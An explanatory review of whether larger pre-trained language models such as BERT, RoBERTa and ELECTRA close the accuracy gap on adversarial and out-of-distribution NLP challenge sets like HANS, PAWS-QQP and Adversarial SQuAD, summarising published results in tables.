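# Model size, debiasing and robustness: do larger pre-trained language models close the gap on adversarial and out-of-distribution tests?

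## What do these test sets measure, and what would closing the gap mean?

Researchers in natural language processing usually train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The score is called in-distribution accuracy because the test examples come from the same source as the training data. Since about 2018, language models have come close to human scores on many such tests. The same models often do badly on challenge sets, which are built so that some superficial rule gives wrong answers. The gap is the difference between the two accuracies. Developers make models larger anyway, so if size alone closed the gap, nobody would need special training methods.

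### Pre-training, fine-tuning and three model families

Pre-trained language models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict words missing from a large body of text. The missing words are the answers, so people don't have to label the text. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training the whole network on examples that people have labelled for one task, typically a few hundred thousand.

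BERT, which Google released in 2018, made this approach standard. Its base version has about 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and its large version has about 340 million. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, keeps BERT's architecture, and its base and large versions have about 125 million and 355 million parameters. XLNet, also from 2019, comes in similar sizes but learns by predicting words in shuffled orders instead of filling in blanks.

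RoBERTa differs from BERT mainly in how it was trained. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT was pre-trained on 16GB of text and RoBERTa on about 160GB. RoBERTa's developers also trained for longer, in larger batches, and dropped one of BERT's two pre-training objectives. Moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large therefore changes the training data and procedure as well as the model's size. A comparison between a base and a large model isolates the effect of size only if both belong to the same family and were fine-tuned in the same way.

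### Three tasks and their training sets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The usual training set is MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* by showing crowdworkers a sentence and asking them to write three more: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. One pair from the development set, labeled neutral, has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy".

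The usual source for paraphrase detection is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 364,000 training pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. A model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For example, "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" count as paraphrases.

The question-answering dataset *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with 107,785 questions, each answered by a stretch of the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from a paragraph that says precipitation "falls under gravity". Besides exact matches, researchers report F1, which gives partial credit for words that a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

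### How a shortcut arises

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", but doesn't entail it, because in the premise the actor pays the doctor. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will get this pair wrong. That rule, called the lexical overlap heuristic, is an example of a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't hold for the task in general.

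In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs in which the rule gives the right label and 261 in which it gives the wrong one, so it works in 89% of the cases where it applies. Because training lowers the average error, a model is penalized very little for adopting the rule. The 261 counterexamples are also weaker evidence against the rule than they look, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"). A second shortcut, linking negation with contradiction, would give the right label for those pairs and leave the first shortcut in place. Tu and colleagues counted more counterexamples, 727, but that is still under 0.2% of the training set.

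The imbalance probably comes from how people write hypotheses under time pressure. The quickest way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that in SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. It found a similar trend in MNLI. An in-distribution test cannot expose the shortcut, because its pairs come from the same crowdworkers with the same habits.

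### Challenge sets that target a known shortcut

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, targets word overlap in NLI. It covers the lexical overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it:

- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its own words ("The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced").
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept").

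Each of the three heuristics has five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it fails. Each template was used to generate 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all. On a sample of these, three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and crowdworkers 76%. The crowdworkers' errors fell about equally on both labels, so overlap probably did not mislead them.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" is often unclear for its sentences. A model fine-tuned on MNLI chooses among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took the highest-scoring one and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Adding the scores for those two labels before choosing a label made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on a single label.

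PAWS does for paraphrases roughly what HANS does for inference. QQP contains only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and four in five of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) used a program to swap words within real sentences and a language model to filter out unnatural results. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" People corrected the sentences, and five raters judged each pair. The dataset includes only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The part based on Quora questions, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, of which 11,988 are for training. Only 677 are left for testing, so a score near 40% has a 95% margin of sampling error of almost four points either way.

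Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on MNLI hypotheses without their premises, and it still got about 53% right, partly because words such as "never" and "nothing" often appear in contradictions. MNLI-hard consists of the test examples that this classifier got wrong. It is a less clean test than HANS because, as Gururangan and colleagues warn, filtering can create new clues. For example, once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word signals the other two labels.

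FEVER-Symmetric avoids this problem by balancing the clues across labels. FEVER is a dataset for fact verification, a task similar to NLI in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a BERT model given only the claim reached 61.7% accuracy, largely because phrases like "did not" tend to appear in refuted claims. They then took pairs such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English, and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence that both say he is American. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so the claim alone carries no information about the label. The first of the dataset's two versions has 956 such pairs.

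Adversarial SQuAD tests whether a model relies on word overlap between a question and a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote a program that changes names, numbers and adjectives in the question, then combines it with a made-up answer of the right type to form a statement. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the true answer, and the program adds one of the remaining sentences to the paragraph. AddOneSent picks the sentence at random. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so two models may get different sentences. Taking the worst of several tries also lowers human scores, with F1 falling from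 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent but only to 89.2 under AddOneSent. AddOneSent is therefore fairer for comparing model sizes.

### A challenge set written to fool a model

For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write hypotheses that a model would misclassify, rather than hypotheses that test a particular shortcut. Each writer saw a passage and a target label, submitted a hypothesis, saw the model's probabilities, and tried again until the model erred or the tries ran out. Other people checked the label, and only confirmed failures entered the test sets. Writers used whatever worked, from idioms to background facts, so a low ANLI score shows that a model has weaknesses but doesn't identify them.

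Scores also depend on which model the examples were written to fool. In the first of three rounds, that model was BERT-large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. The round's test set contains only examples that this model got wrong, so it scores 0% by design. The second and third rounds used groups of RoBERTa models instead. Comparisons between the two families are therefore skewed towards RoBERTa in the first round and towards BERT in the later ones. The first round also puts BERT-large at an unfair disadvantage against BERT-base.

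### What counts as a low score

An accuracy of 40% means different things on different test sets, and PAWS-QQP scores are the most confusing. Only 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" about 69%. These baselines are approximate because Zhang and colleagues give the 31.3% figure for the whole collection, not for the 677 test pairs. Many published scores lie between 30% and 50%, which is worse than random guessing, because the models follow the shortcut consistently. Even a model that scored 60% would do worse than one that always answered "not a paraphrase". *Mind the Trade-off (2020)* reports results for the two labels separately, which is the better practice.

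| Test set | Random guess | Best constant answer | Model that only follows the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 50% | 50% | 50% (100% on one half, 0% on the other) |
| PAWS-QQP | 50% | about 69% | about 31% |
| MNLI-hard | 33% | not reported | 0% for the classifier that defined the set |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ANLI | 33% | 33% | no single shortcut |

Always predicting the most frequent label gives about 36% accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set. On QQP it gives 63%, based on the development-set counts in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), so QQP has a much higher baseline than MNLI. The baseline on SQuAD is close to zero, as Rajpurkar and colleagues measured about 4 F1 for random guessing and about 20 for a method based on word overlap.

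### Three meanings of "closing the gap"

People who say that a larger model closes the gap may mean that its accuracy on the challenge set is higher. They may also mean that the gap itself, in-distribution accuracy minus challenge accuracy, is smaller. The third and most demanding meaning is effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined for image models. Better models tend to do better on every test, so the authors first fit a trend line through many ordinary models, giving the shifted-test accuracy β(x) to expect at standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it scores beyond that:

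$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point in-distribution goes with 1.5 extra points on some challenge set, and that a model scoring 84% in-distribution typically scores 60% on the challenge set.

| Invented model | In-distribution | Challenge set | Gap | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
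|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 84 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 0 |
| Large | 88 | 66 | 22 | 66 | 0 |
| Base, special training | 83 | 64 | 19 | 58.5 | +5.5 |

The large model gains six points on the challenge set and its gap shrinks by two, but its effective robustness stays at zero because any ordinary model with 88% in-distribution accuracy would score the same. The specially trained base model scores lower than the large one on both tests, but it is the only one that beats the trend. The gap is also an unreliable measure. The large model removed a quarter of the base model's in-distribution errors (4 points of 16) but only 15% of its challenge errors (6 of 40), so the gap in points can narrow even when progress is slower on the hard examples. If the trend were flatter, with half a point gained on the challenge set for each in-distribution point, the large model would score 62% on the challenge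 set and its gap would widen to 26 points.

Both kinds of trend occur in real data. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models (2020)* fitted lines for SQuAD models on four new test sets and obtained slopes from 0.92 to 1.36. Where the slope is above 1, the gap narrows as models improve, even with no gain in effective robustness.

Challenge accuracy is the more useful measure for somebody choosing a system. Effective robustness is better suited to the more scientific question of whether size helps on hard examples beyond making the model better in general. However, it can make a bad method look good, because a method that lowers accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test may still land above the line. Taori and colleagues found image models that did this, and they recommend also checking that accuracy on the shifted test rose.

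Measuring effective robustness requires a reliable trend line, which is hard to get for challenge sets. The line is usually straight only after a logit transformation, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Taori and colleagues found a bend instead on images selected because one particular model had misclassified them, with weaker models stuck near chance and stronger ones improving steeply. ANLI selects its examples in a similar way. Fitting a line also requires many models. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350, all judged against SQuAD. Tu and colleagues compared four pre-trained models on HANS and PAWS-QQP, enough to report challenge accuracy and the gap but too few to fit a reliable trend.

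## How much does a larger model gain on inference and paraphrase tests?

With ordinary fine-tuning, the large version of a model usually scores 3 to 10 points higher on HANS than the base version. On PAWS-QQP the gains are smaller and less reliable, and even models with billions of parameters do worse than a rule that answers "not a paraphrase" every time. Training a model for longer often helps as much as making it bigger.

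### Base against large

Three groups of researchers compared base and large models from the same families. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model with five random seeds for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the model from the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, used ten seeds, trained on MNLI and SNLI together for about two epochs, and included XLNet. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned each model on MNLI 3 times with a standard Hugging Face training program and 3 to 16 times with their own.

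In the table, arrows run from base to large. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies.

| Experiment | Model | In-distribution | Challenge set | Gap | Part of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNLI to HANS** | | | | | |
| Tu and colleagues | BERT | 84.5 → 86.2 | 62.5 → 71.4 | 22.0 → 14.8 | 33% |
| | RoBERTa | 87.4 → 89.1 | 74.1 → 77.1 | 13.3 → 12.0 | 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BERT | 84.7 → 86.6 | 62.3 → 72.4 | 22.4 → 14.2 | 37% |
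| | RoBERTa | 87.6 → 90.0 | 72.5 → 75.9 | 15.2 → 14.1 | 7% |
| | XLNet | 86.8 → 89.5 | 66.3 → 75.8 | 20.5 → 13.7 | 33% |
| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | BERT | 83.7 → 85.9 | 54.0 → 72.0 | 29.8 → 13.9 | 53% |
| | RoBERTa | 87.5 → 90.3 | 73.1 → 80.0 | 14.4 → 10.3 | 28% |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | BERT | 84.0 → 86.5 | 69.0 → 77.8 | 15.0 → 8.7 | 42% |
| | RoBERTa | 87.5 → 90.0 | 77.7 → 82.1 | 9.8 → 7.9 | 19% |
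| **QQP to PAWS-QQP** | | | | | |
| Tu and colleagues | BERT | 90.8 → 91.3 | 36.1 → 40.1 | 54.7 → 51.2 | 6% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.5 → 89.0 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 48.9 → 49.5 | none |

BERT-large closes between a third and a half of BERT-base's gap on HANS. XLNet-large also closes a third, but RoBERTa-large closes only 7% to 28%. The gap is accuracy on MNLI, which has three labels, minus accuracy on HANS, which has two. This limits how large it can get, since a model with 85% on MNLI that always answers "entailment" on HANS still scores 50% there, a gap of 35 points. BERT-base's gap is 22 points in two of the experiments, more than half of that worst case.

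RoBERTa has less to gain because its base version already scores far above BERT-base. In all four comparisons, RoBERTa-base roughly matches or slightly beats BERT-large on HANS with about a third of the parameters. On this test, RoBERTa's pre-training helped about as much as tripling the size of BERT.

Comparing the share of errors removed on HANS and MNLI shows whether size helps with HANS in particular or improves the model generally. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, BERT-large removed 24% of BERT-base's errors on HANS and 11% on MNLI. RoBERTa-large removed 12% of RoBERTa-base's errors on HANS and 13% on MNLI. The other RoBERTa comparisons look similar, except in the data from Zhou and colleagues, where the larger model removed 13% of the errors on HANS and 19% on MNLI. For RoBERTa, there is little sign that size helps more with pairs on which the shortcut fails.

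The biggest gain in the table, 18 points for BERT under the standard training program, is largely because BERT-base scored so low. It scored 54% on HANS with that program and 69% with Bhargava and colleagues' own program, though the architecture and training data were the same and MNLI accuracy barely differed. With the better program, BERT-large gained only 9 points over BERT-base. Bhargava and colleagues also found that other published HANS scores for BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%, so comparing one group's base model with another group's large model is almost useless on this test. Single runs are also unreliable. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) found that accuracy on one category of HANS varied from 5% to 55% between runs of the same model.

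### Other inference tests

HANS covers only word overlap. Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on SNLI-hard, the SNLI counterpart of MNLI-hard, whose examples a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. The large models scored one to two points higher than the base models, but they improved almost as much on ordinary SNLI. The gap between the two tests therefore narrowed by less than one point, from 9.9 to 9.8 points for BERT, 9.5 to 8.7 for RoBERTa and 10.2 to 9.4 for XLNet. Moving from a base to a large model seems to help much less with clues in the hypothesis than with word overlap.

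They also used a collection of stress tests, which are altered versions of MNLI pairs, each aimed at one difficulty.

| Stress test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 59.6 → 64.5 | 63.4 → 63.1 | 63.7 → 67.5 |
| Negation | 55.4 → 62.3 | 57.4 → 60.0 | 57.2 → 60.5 |
| Antonyms | 65.0 → 72.3 | 73.8 → 79.0 | 75.7 → 84.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | 39.0 → 49.6 | 52.8 → 61.3 | 40.3 → 62.1 |

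The gains on antonyms and numerical reasoning are large, although the numerical reasoning scores have a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points across runs. RoBERTa gains nothing on word overlap, which is odd because it does gain on HANS, which targets the same shortcut. This is a reason not to treat a HANS score as a measure of how a model handles overlap in general.

### Small models, and ALBERT

Bhargava and colleagues also fine-tuned four versions of BERT smaller than base. With the standard program, accuracy on MNLI rose from 64.5% for BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) to 79.6% for BERT-medium (41.7 million), while accuracy on HANS stayed at 50% to 51%. With their own program, no small BERT scored above 52.3% on HANS. Extrapolating from these four models would lead to the wrong conclusion that size never helps on HANS.

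ALBERT, a variant of BERT, is an exception to the pattern. It reuses one set of weights in all of its layers, so the base and large versions have only about 11 million and 17 million parameters, fewer than BERT-small's 29 million. Yet they scored 66.6% and 70.6% on HANS with the standard training program, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. ALBERT-base has as many layers as BERT-base and therefore does a similar amount of computation on each sentence, which may matter more than parameter count. But ALBERT's pre-training also differs from BERT's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. With the other training program, the two ALBERT models scored almost the same, 69.2% and 70.5%, and the gap to MNLI stayed at 15 points.

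Model size was one of five approaches that Bhargava and colleagues tried, and the one they judged most promising. The other four did worse, though most of these results come from a single run:

- **Separate encoders.** One copy of BERT read the premise and another read the hypothesis, which should make it harder to match individual words. Accuracy on HANS stayed between 50% and 53%.
- **Adapters.** They froze the pre-trained weights and trained only small layers inserted between them. RoBERTa-large kept its accuracy on MNLI (90.4%) but fell to 75.9% on HANS, and BERT-large fell to 57.2%.
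- **HEX.** This method tries to remove from BERT's internal representation whatever a simple word-based model can capture. It cut accuracy on MNLI to 56% and left HANS at chance.
- **Selecting training data.** RoBERTa-large did well on both tests when trained on a particular quarter of MNLI made up of hard examples, then lost the benefit when they added another 13% of the data. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

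The adapter result is the most informative of these because two ways of fine-tuning the same large model gave nearly equal scores on MNLI but different scores on HANS. The robustness of a large pre-trained model therefore depends on how it is fine-tuned.

Bhargava and colleagues also tested the base models on MNLI examples on which the models had low confidence, after inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing random characters in 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. Random damage should push answers in all directions, so these results indicate that both BERT and RoBERTa were leaning towards "entailment". The models had been trained for four epochs, long enough for the base models to score well above chance on HANS in the same researchers' experiments.

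### Longer fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, varied size and training time together. They fine-tuned each model six times, using two learning rates with three seeds each, and reported medians after one epoch and after six. To measure reliance on word overlap they split each test set into examples where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label and examples where it gives the wrong one, and subtracted:

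$$\mathrm{HEUR} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{heuristic right}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{heuristic wrong}}$$

A model that only follows the heuristic scores 100, and one that ignores it should score near 0. The inference tests use the third of HANS that covers the general overlap heuristic, labelled HANS-Overlap. The paraphrase tests use PAWS-QQP and add ELECTRA, a model pre-trained to spot words that another network has replaced.

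The overall accuracies in the next table are calculated as averages of the two columns before them, weighted by the number of examples of each kind. Arrows again point from the base model to the large one.

| Model and training | Development set | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | Overall | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HANS-Overlap** | | | | | |
| BERT, 1 epoch | 83.8 → 84.9 | 97.3 → 91.1 | 3.6 → 27.6 | 50 → 59 | 93.7 → 63.5 |
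| BERT, 6 epochs | 84.5 → 85.8 | 62.0 → 82.6 | 43.5 → 68.0 | 53 → 75 | 18.5 → 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, 1 epoch | 85.9 → 87.8 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 9.7 → 81.4 | 55 → 91 | 89.7 → 18.4 |
| RoBERTa, 6 epochs | 87.1 → 89.3 | 98.0 → 99.6 | 76.8 → 92.4 | 87 → 96 | 21.2 → 4.2* |
| **PAWS-QQP** | | | | | |
| RoBERTa, 1 epoch | 89.4 → 89.1 | 93.7 → 95.0 | 9.3 → 19.0 | 33 → 40 | 84.4 → 76.0 |
| RoBERTa, 6 epochs | 91.6 → 91.9 | 90.1 → 94.8 | 21.9 → 23.9 | 41 → 44 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
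| ELECTRA, 1 epoch | 90.0 → 90.8 | 89.3 → 98.4 | 17.5 → 23.9 | 38 → 45 | 71.8 → 74.5 |
| ELECTRA, 6 epochs | 91.8 → 92.5 | 89.5 → 93.7 | 35.1 → 42.0 | 50 → 57 | 54.4 → 51.7 |

*Bandel and colleagues report 4.2, but the two accuracies they give differ by 7.2. The differences in all the other rows are correct, so 4.2 is probably a mistake.

The RoBERTa results show most clearly that longer training can substitute for a larger model. RoBERTa-base gets 9.7% of the misleading HANS-Overlap pairs right after one epoch and 76.8% after six. RoBERTa-large gets 81.4% right after one epoch and 92.4% after six. Longer training adds computation only once, whereas a larger model needs more computation every time it runs.

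The HEUR score is only useful alongside the accuracies it is calculated from. BERT-base's score falls from 93.7 to 18.5 between one and six epochs of training, but its overall accuracy on HANS-Overlap only rises from 50% to 53%. After one epoch it labels nearly everything as entailment, and after six it is not far from guessing. It has largely stopped applying the heuristic without learning a reliable alternative. BERT-large has a similar HEUR score after six epochs, 14.6, but its accuracy is 75%.

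Tu and colleagues saw a similar effect of training time in BERT-base. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until around the tenth. They suggest that the few training examples that contradict the shortcut take longer to learn. They think the longer training is why they got 62.5% on HANS from BERT-base when McCoy and colleagues had reported 53.8%.

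### What the development set hides

Researchers usually decide when to stop training, and which model to keep, by accuracy on an in-distribution development set. In Bandel and colleagues' results, neither model size nor training time changes that accuracy much. Between the first and sixth epochs, RoBERTa-base gains 1.2 points on the MNLI development set but 67 points on the misleading pairs in HANS-Overlap. A researcher who checked only the development set would therefore have little reason to continue training.

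Zhou and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 500 training steps and ranked the copies by accuracy on each test. The MNLI and SNLI rankings had a correlation above 0.95. Rankings on the challenge sets correlated only weakly with those two, and the stress tests for word overlap and numerical reasoning had among the weakest correlations.

This can also distort comparisons between sizes, as Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They fine-tuned seven versions of OPT, Meta's family of language models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and the same pre-training data. Each run used only 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, and they repeated it with ten different samples. When they kept the copy with the best in-distribution accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS-Overlap. For MNLI, the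 average rose by about 10 points from the 125-million to the 6.7-billion model, then fell slightly at 30 billion.

Smaller models also did well when Mosbach and colleagues picked the copy that scored best on HANS-Overlap itself. Seven of the ten runs with 2.7 billion parameters and training on RTE scored at least as well on HANS-Overlap as on RTE. The smaller models had done well on HANS-Overlap at some point during training, but the usual selection rule had discarded those copies. Selecting on the test set would be cheating in an ordinary evaluation, but Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 challenge examples were enough to tell good copies from bad ones. Accuracy on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set. A developer who can label 50 pairs could therefore get some of the apparent benefit of a larger model from a smaller one.

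### Is the gain on PAWS marginal or consistent?

Tu and colleagues described the improvement from larger models and more pre-training data as marginal on PAWS-QQP. Bandel and colleagues took this as a claim about size and training time in general, and replied that the effect is "consistent and non marginal". The two papers do not really disagree about HANS, where Tu and colleagues also reported gains of 5 to 10 points from size and pre-training data. They differ only over PAWS-QQP, and both present little evidence of a reliable gain on that test.

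On PAWS-QQP, Tu and colleagues found that the larger model scored 4 points higher for BERT and 3 points lower for RoBERTa. The loss probably means little. RoBERTa-large also did worse than RoBERTa-base on ordinary QQP, where its standard deviation of 3.1 points across the five runs suggests that some runs went badly. Its standard deviation on PAWS-QQP was 4.8 points, so the loss is only about 1.3 standard errors. Bandel and colleagues reported medians, which one or two failed runs hardly affect, and found RoBERTa-large slightly ahead of RoBERTa-base.

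By the paper's own HEUR score, however, the larger model relied more on overlap in two of the four PAWS comparisons, because it also improved on the true paraphrases, where the heuristic gives the right answer. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose in all four comparisons, by 2 to 10 points, though the smallest gain was about ten pairs out of 486. HANS-Overlap and a question-answering test support the claim of a large effect, but PAWS does not.

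None of these models comes close to solving PAWS-QQP. The best, ELECTRA-large after six epochs, gets 42% of the misleading pairs right and 56.6% of all pairs. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8% on all pairs, by Bandel and colleagues' count of the labels. Small gains between 30% and 45% are also hard to interpret. Tu and colleagues trained a BERT-base without pre-training, and it scored 40.6%, higher than the pre-trained BERT-base and about level with BERT-large. It was much worse at ordinary QQP, so it can hardly have understood the questions better. It may have followed the overlap shortcut less consistently.

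### Beyond the large size

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model for three epochs and averaged the results over three seeds, except for the biggest models, which they trained once. Google's T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as RoBERTa-large, had the best score on PAWS-QQP, at about 51%, compared with 92% on QQP. Mosbach and colleagues, who used 16 training examples per run, found no clear relation between size and performance on paraphrases. Only 10 of their 70 fine-tuned models did better on QQP itself than always giving the most common answer.

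Results on HANS vary by part of the test. DeBERTa-v3-base, a later relative of BERT with 184 million parameters, reached 98.5% on the lexical overlap part (HANS-Overlap). On the parts that test the two narrower heuristics, no model with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy scored above 71.2% (constituent) or 70.3% (subsequence). RoBERTa-base had already scored 70.0% and 63.9% on these parts in experiments by Tu and colleagues. Studies that use only HANS-Overlap, including those by Bandel and colleagues and by Mosbach and colleagues, therefore test models on the part of HANS where size helps most.

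Three epochs may have been too few to show what the bigger models can do. In the better runs by Bhargava and colleagues, RoBERTa-large averaged 82% over all of HANS, so it must have averaged at least 73% on the subsequence and constituent parts, even if its lexical overlap score was perfect. Different training data helped more. T5-11B scored 97.8% on the subsequence part and 79.1% on the constituent part after Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on WANLI, an inference dataset that crowdworkers and a language model wrote together.

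They also tested the paraphrase models with CheckList, a set of 53 short tests of basic skills. In one, the model must decide whether "My pet cat eats soy. Is it normal for animals to eat soy?" duplicates the same question about a pet monkey. It does, because the kind of pet is irrelevant. Every model scored at least about 89% on QQP, but on seven of the CheckList tests, including this one, none scored above 60%. The two largest T5 models did better than the smaller ones, though on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did not improve on T5-11B.

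## How much does a larger model gain on question answering, adversarially collected data and text from other sources?

A larger model usually scores higher on these tests too, but it improves about as much on the standard data, so the gap often stays the same. There is less evidence on the effect of size here than there is for HANS. The best-known experiments on Adversarial SQuAD and ANLI included only large models, so they don't show what a base model would have scored.

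### Distracting sentences in question answering

Adversarial SQuAD adds a distracting sentence to a paragraph, which can change a model's answer. One model correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." was added. The test has two versions, AddOneSent, which picks the added sentence at random, and AddSent, which picks the one that most damages the model's answer.

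*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) compares the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SQuAD, with two older recurrent models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| Model | SQuAD | AddOneSent | Gap | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
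| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 24.8 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| BERT-large | 82.5 | 64.6 | 17.9 | 55.9 |
| XLNet-large | 85.2 | 67.7 | 17.5 | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.8 | 70.3 | 15.5 | 61.5 |

The older models lose about 30 points on AddOneSent, and the newer ones lose 16 to 18. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the newer models also have a different architecture and far more pre-training. Among the three large models, which are similar in size, those that score higher on SQuAD also score higher on AddOneSent. RoBERTa-large improves on BERT-large by about the same proportion on both tests, making 19% fewer errors on SQuAD and 16% fewer on AddOneSent.

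The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested had an F1 of 93.8 on SQuAD and 85.0 on AddOneSent, a drop of 8.8 points, compared with 3.4 for people. These F1 scores aren't comparable with the exact-match scores in the table. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the published AddOneSent file contains 1,000 unaltered questions alongside 787 altered ones, and they removed the unaltered ones. Leaving them in inflates the score. Their best AddSent score, 84.1, is surprisingly close to the AddOneSent score, probably because they averaged over all 2,560 altered examples instead of taking the worst one for each question.

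### A direct comparison of sizes

Bandel and colleagues compared base and large models on ALSQA, a test set they built from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the paragraph. Crowdworkers reworded 365 questions to share more words with the paragraph, without changing their meaning or whether they had an answer. For example, one question is "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" Its paragraph describes how American car makers shrank their cars in the late 1970s, and mentions vehicle categories, Chrysler and 1977, but doesn't answer the question.

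The model only has to decide whether each question is answerable. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label for the answerable questions and the wrong one for the 174 unanswerable ones. In the table, overall accuracy on ALSQA is the average of the accuracies on these two groups, weighted by the number of questions in each, and the gap is the difference between that average and accuracy on SQuAD 2.0.

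| ELECTRA | SQuAD 2.0 | Answerable | Unanswerable | ALSQA overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 epoch | 83.5 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 73.1 | 10.4 |
| Large, 1 epoch | 90.3 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 9.5 |
| Base, 6 epochs | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| Large, 6 epochs | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 82.1 | 8.9 |

After one epoch, ELECTRA-large answers about 31 more of the unanswerable questions correctly than ELECTRA-base, too many to attribute to chance. The difference in accuracy between answerable and unanswerable questions falls from 37 points for ELECTRA-base to 18 for ELECTRA-large, so the larger model relies less on overlap.

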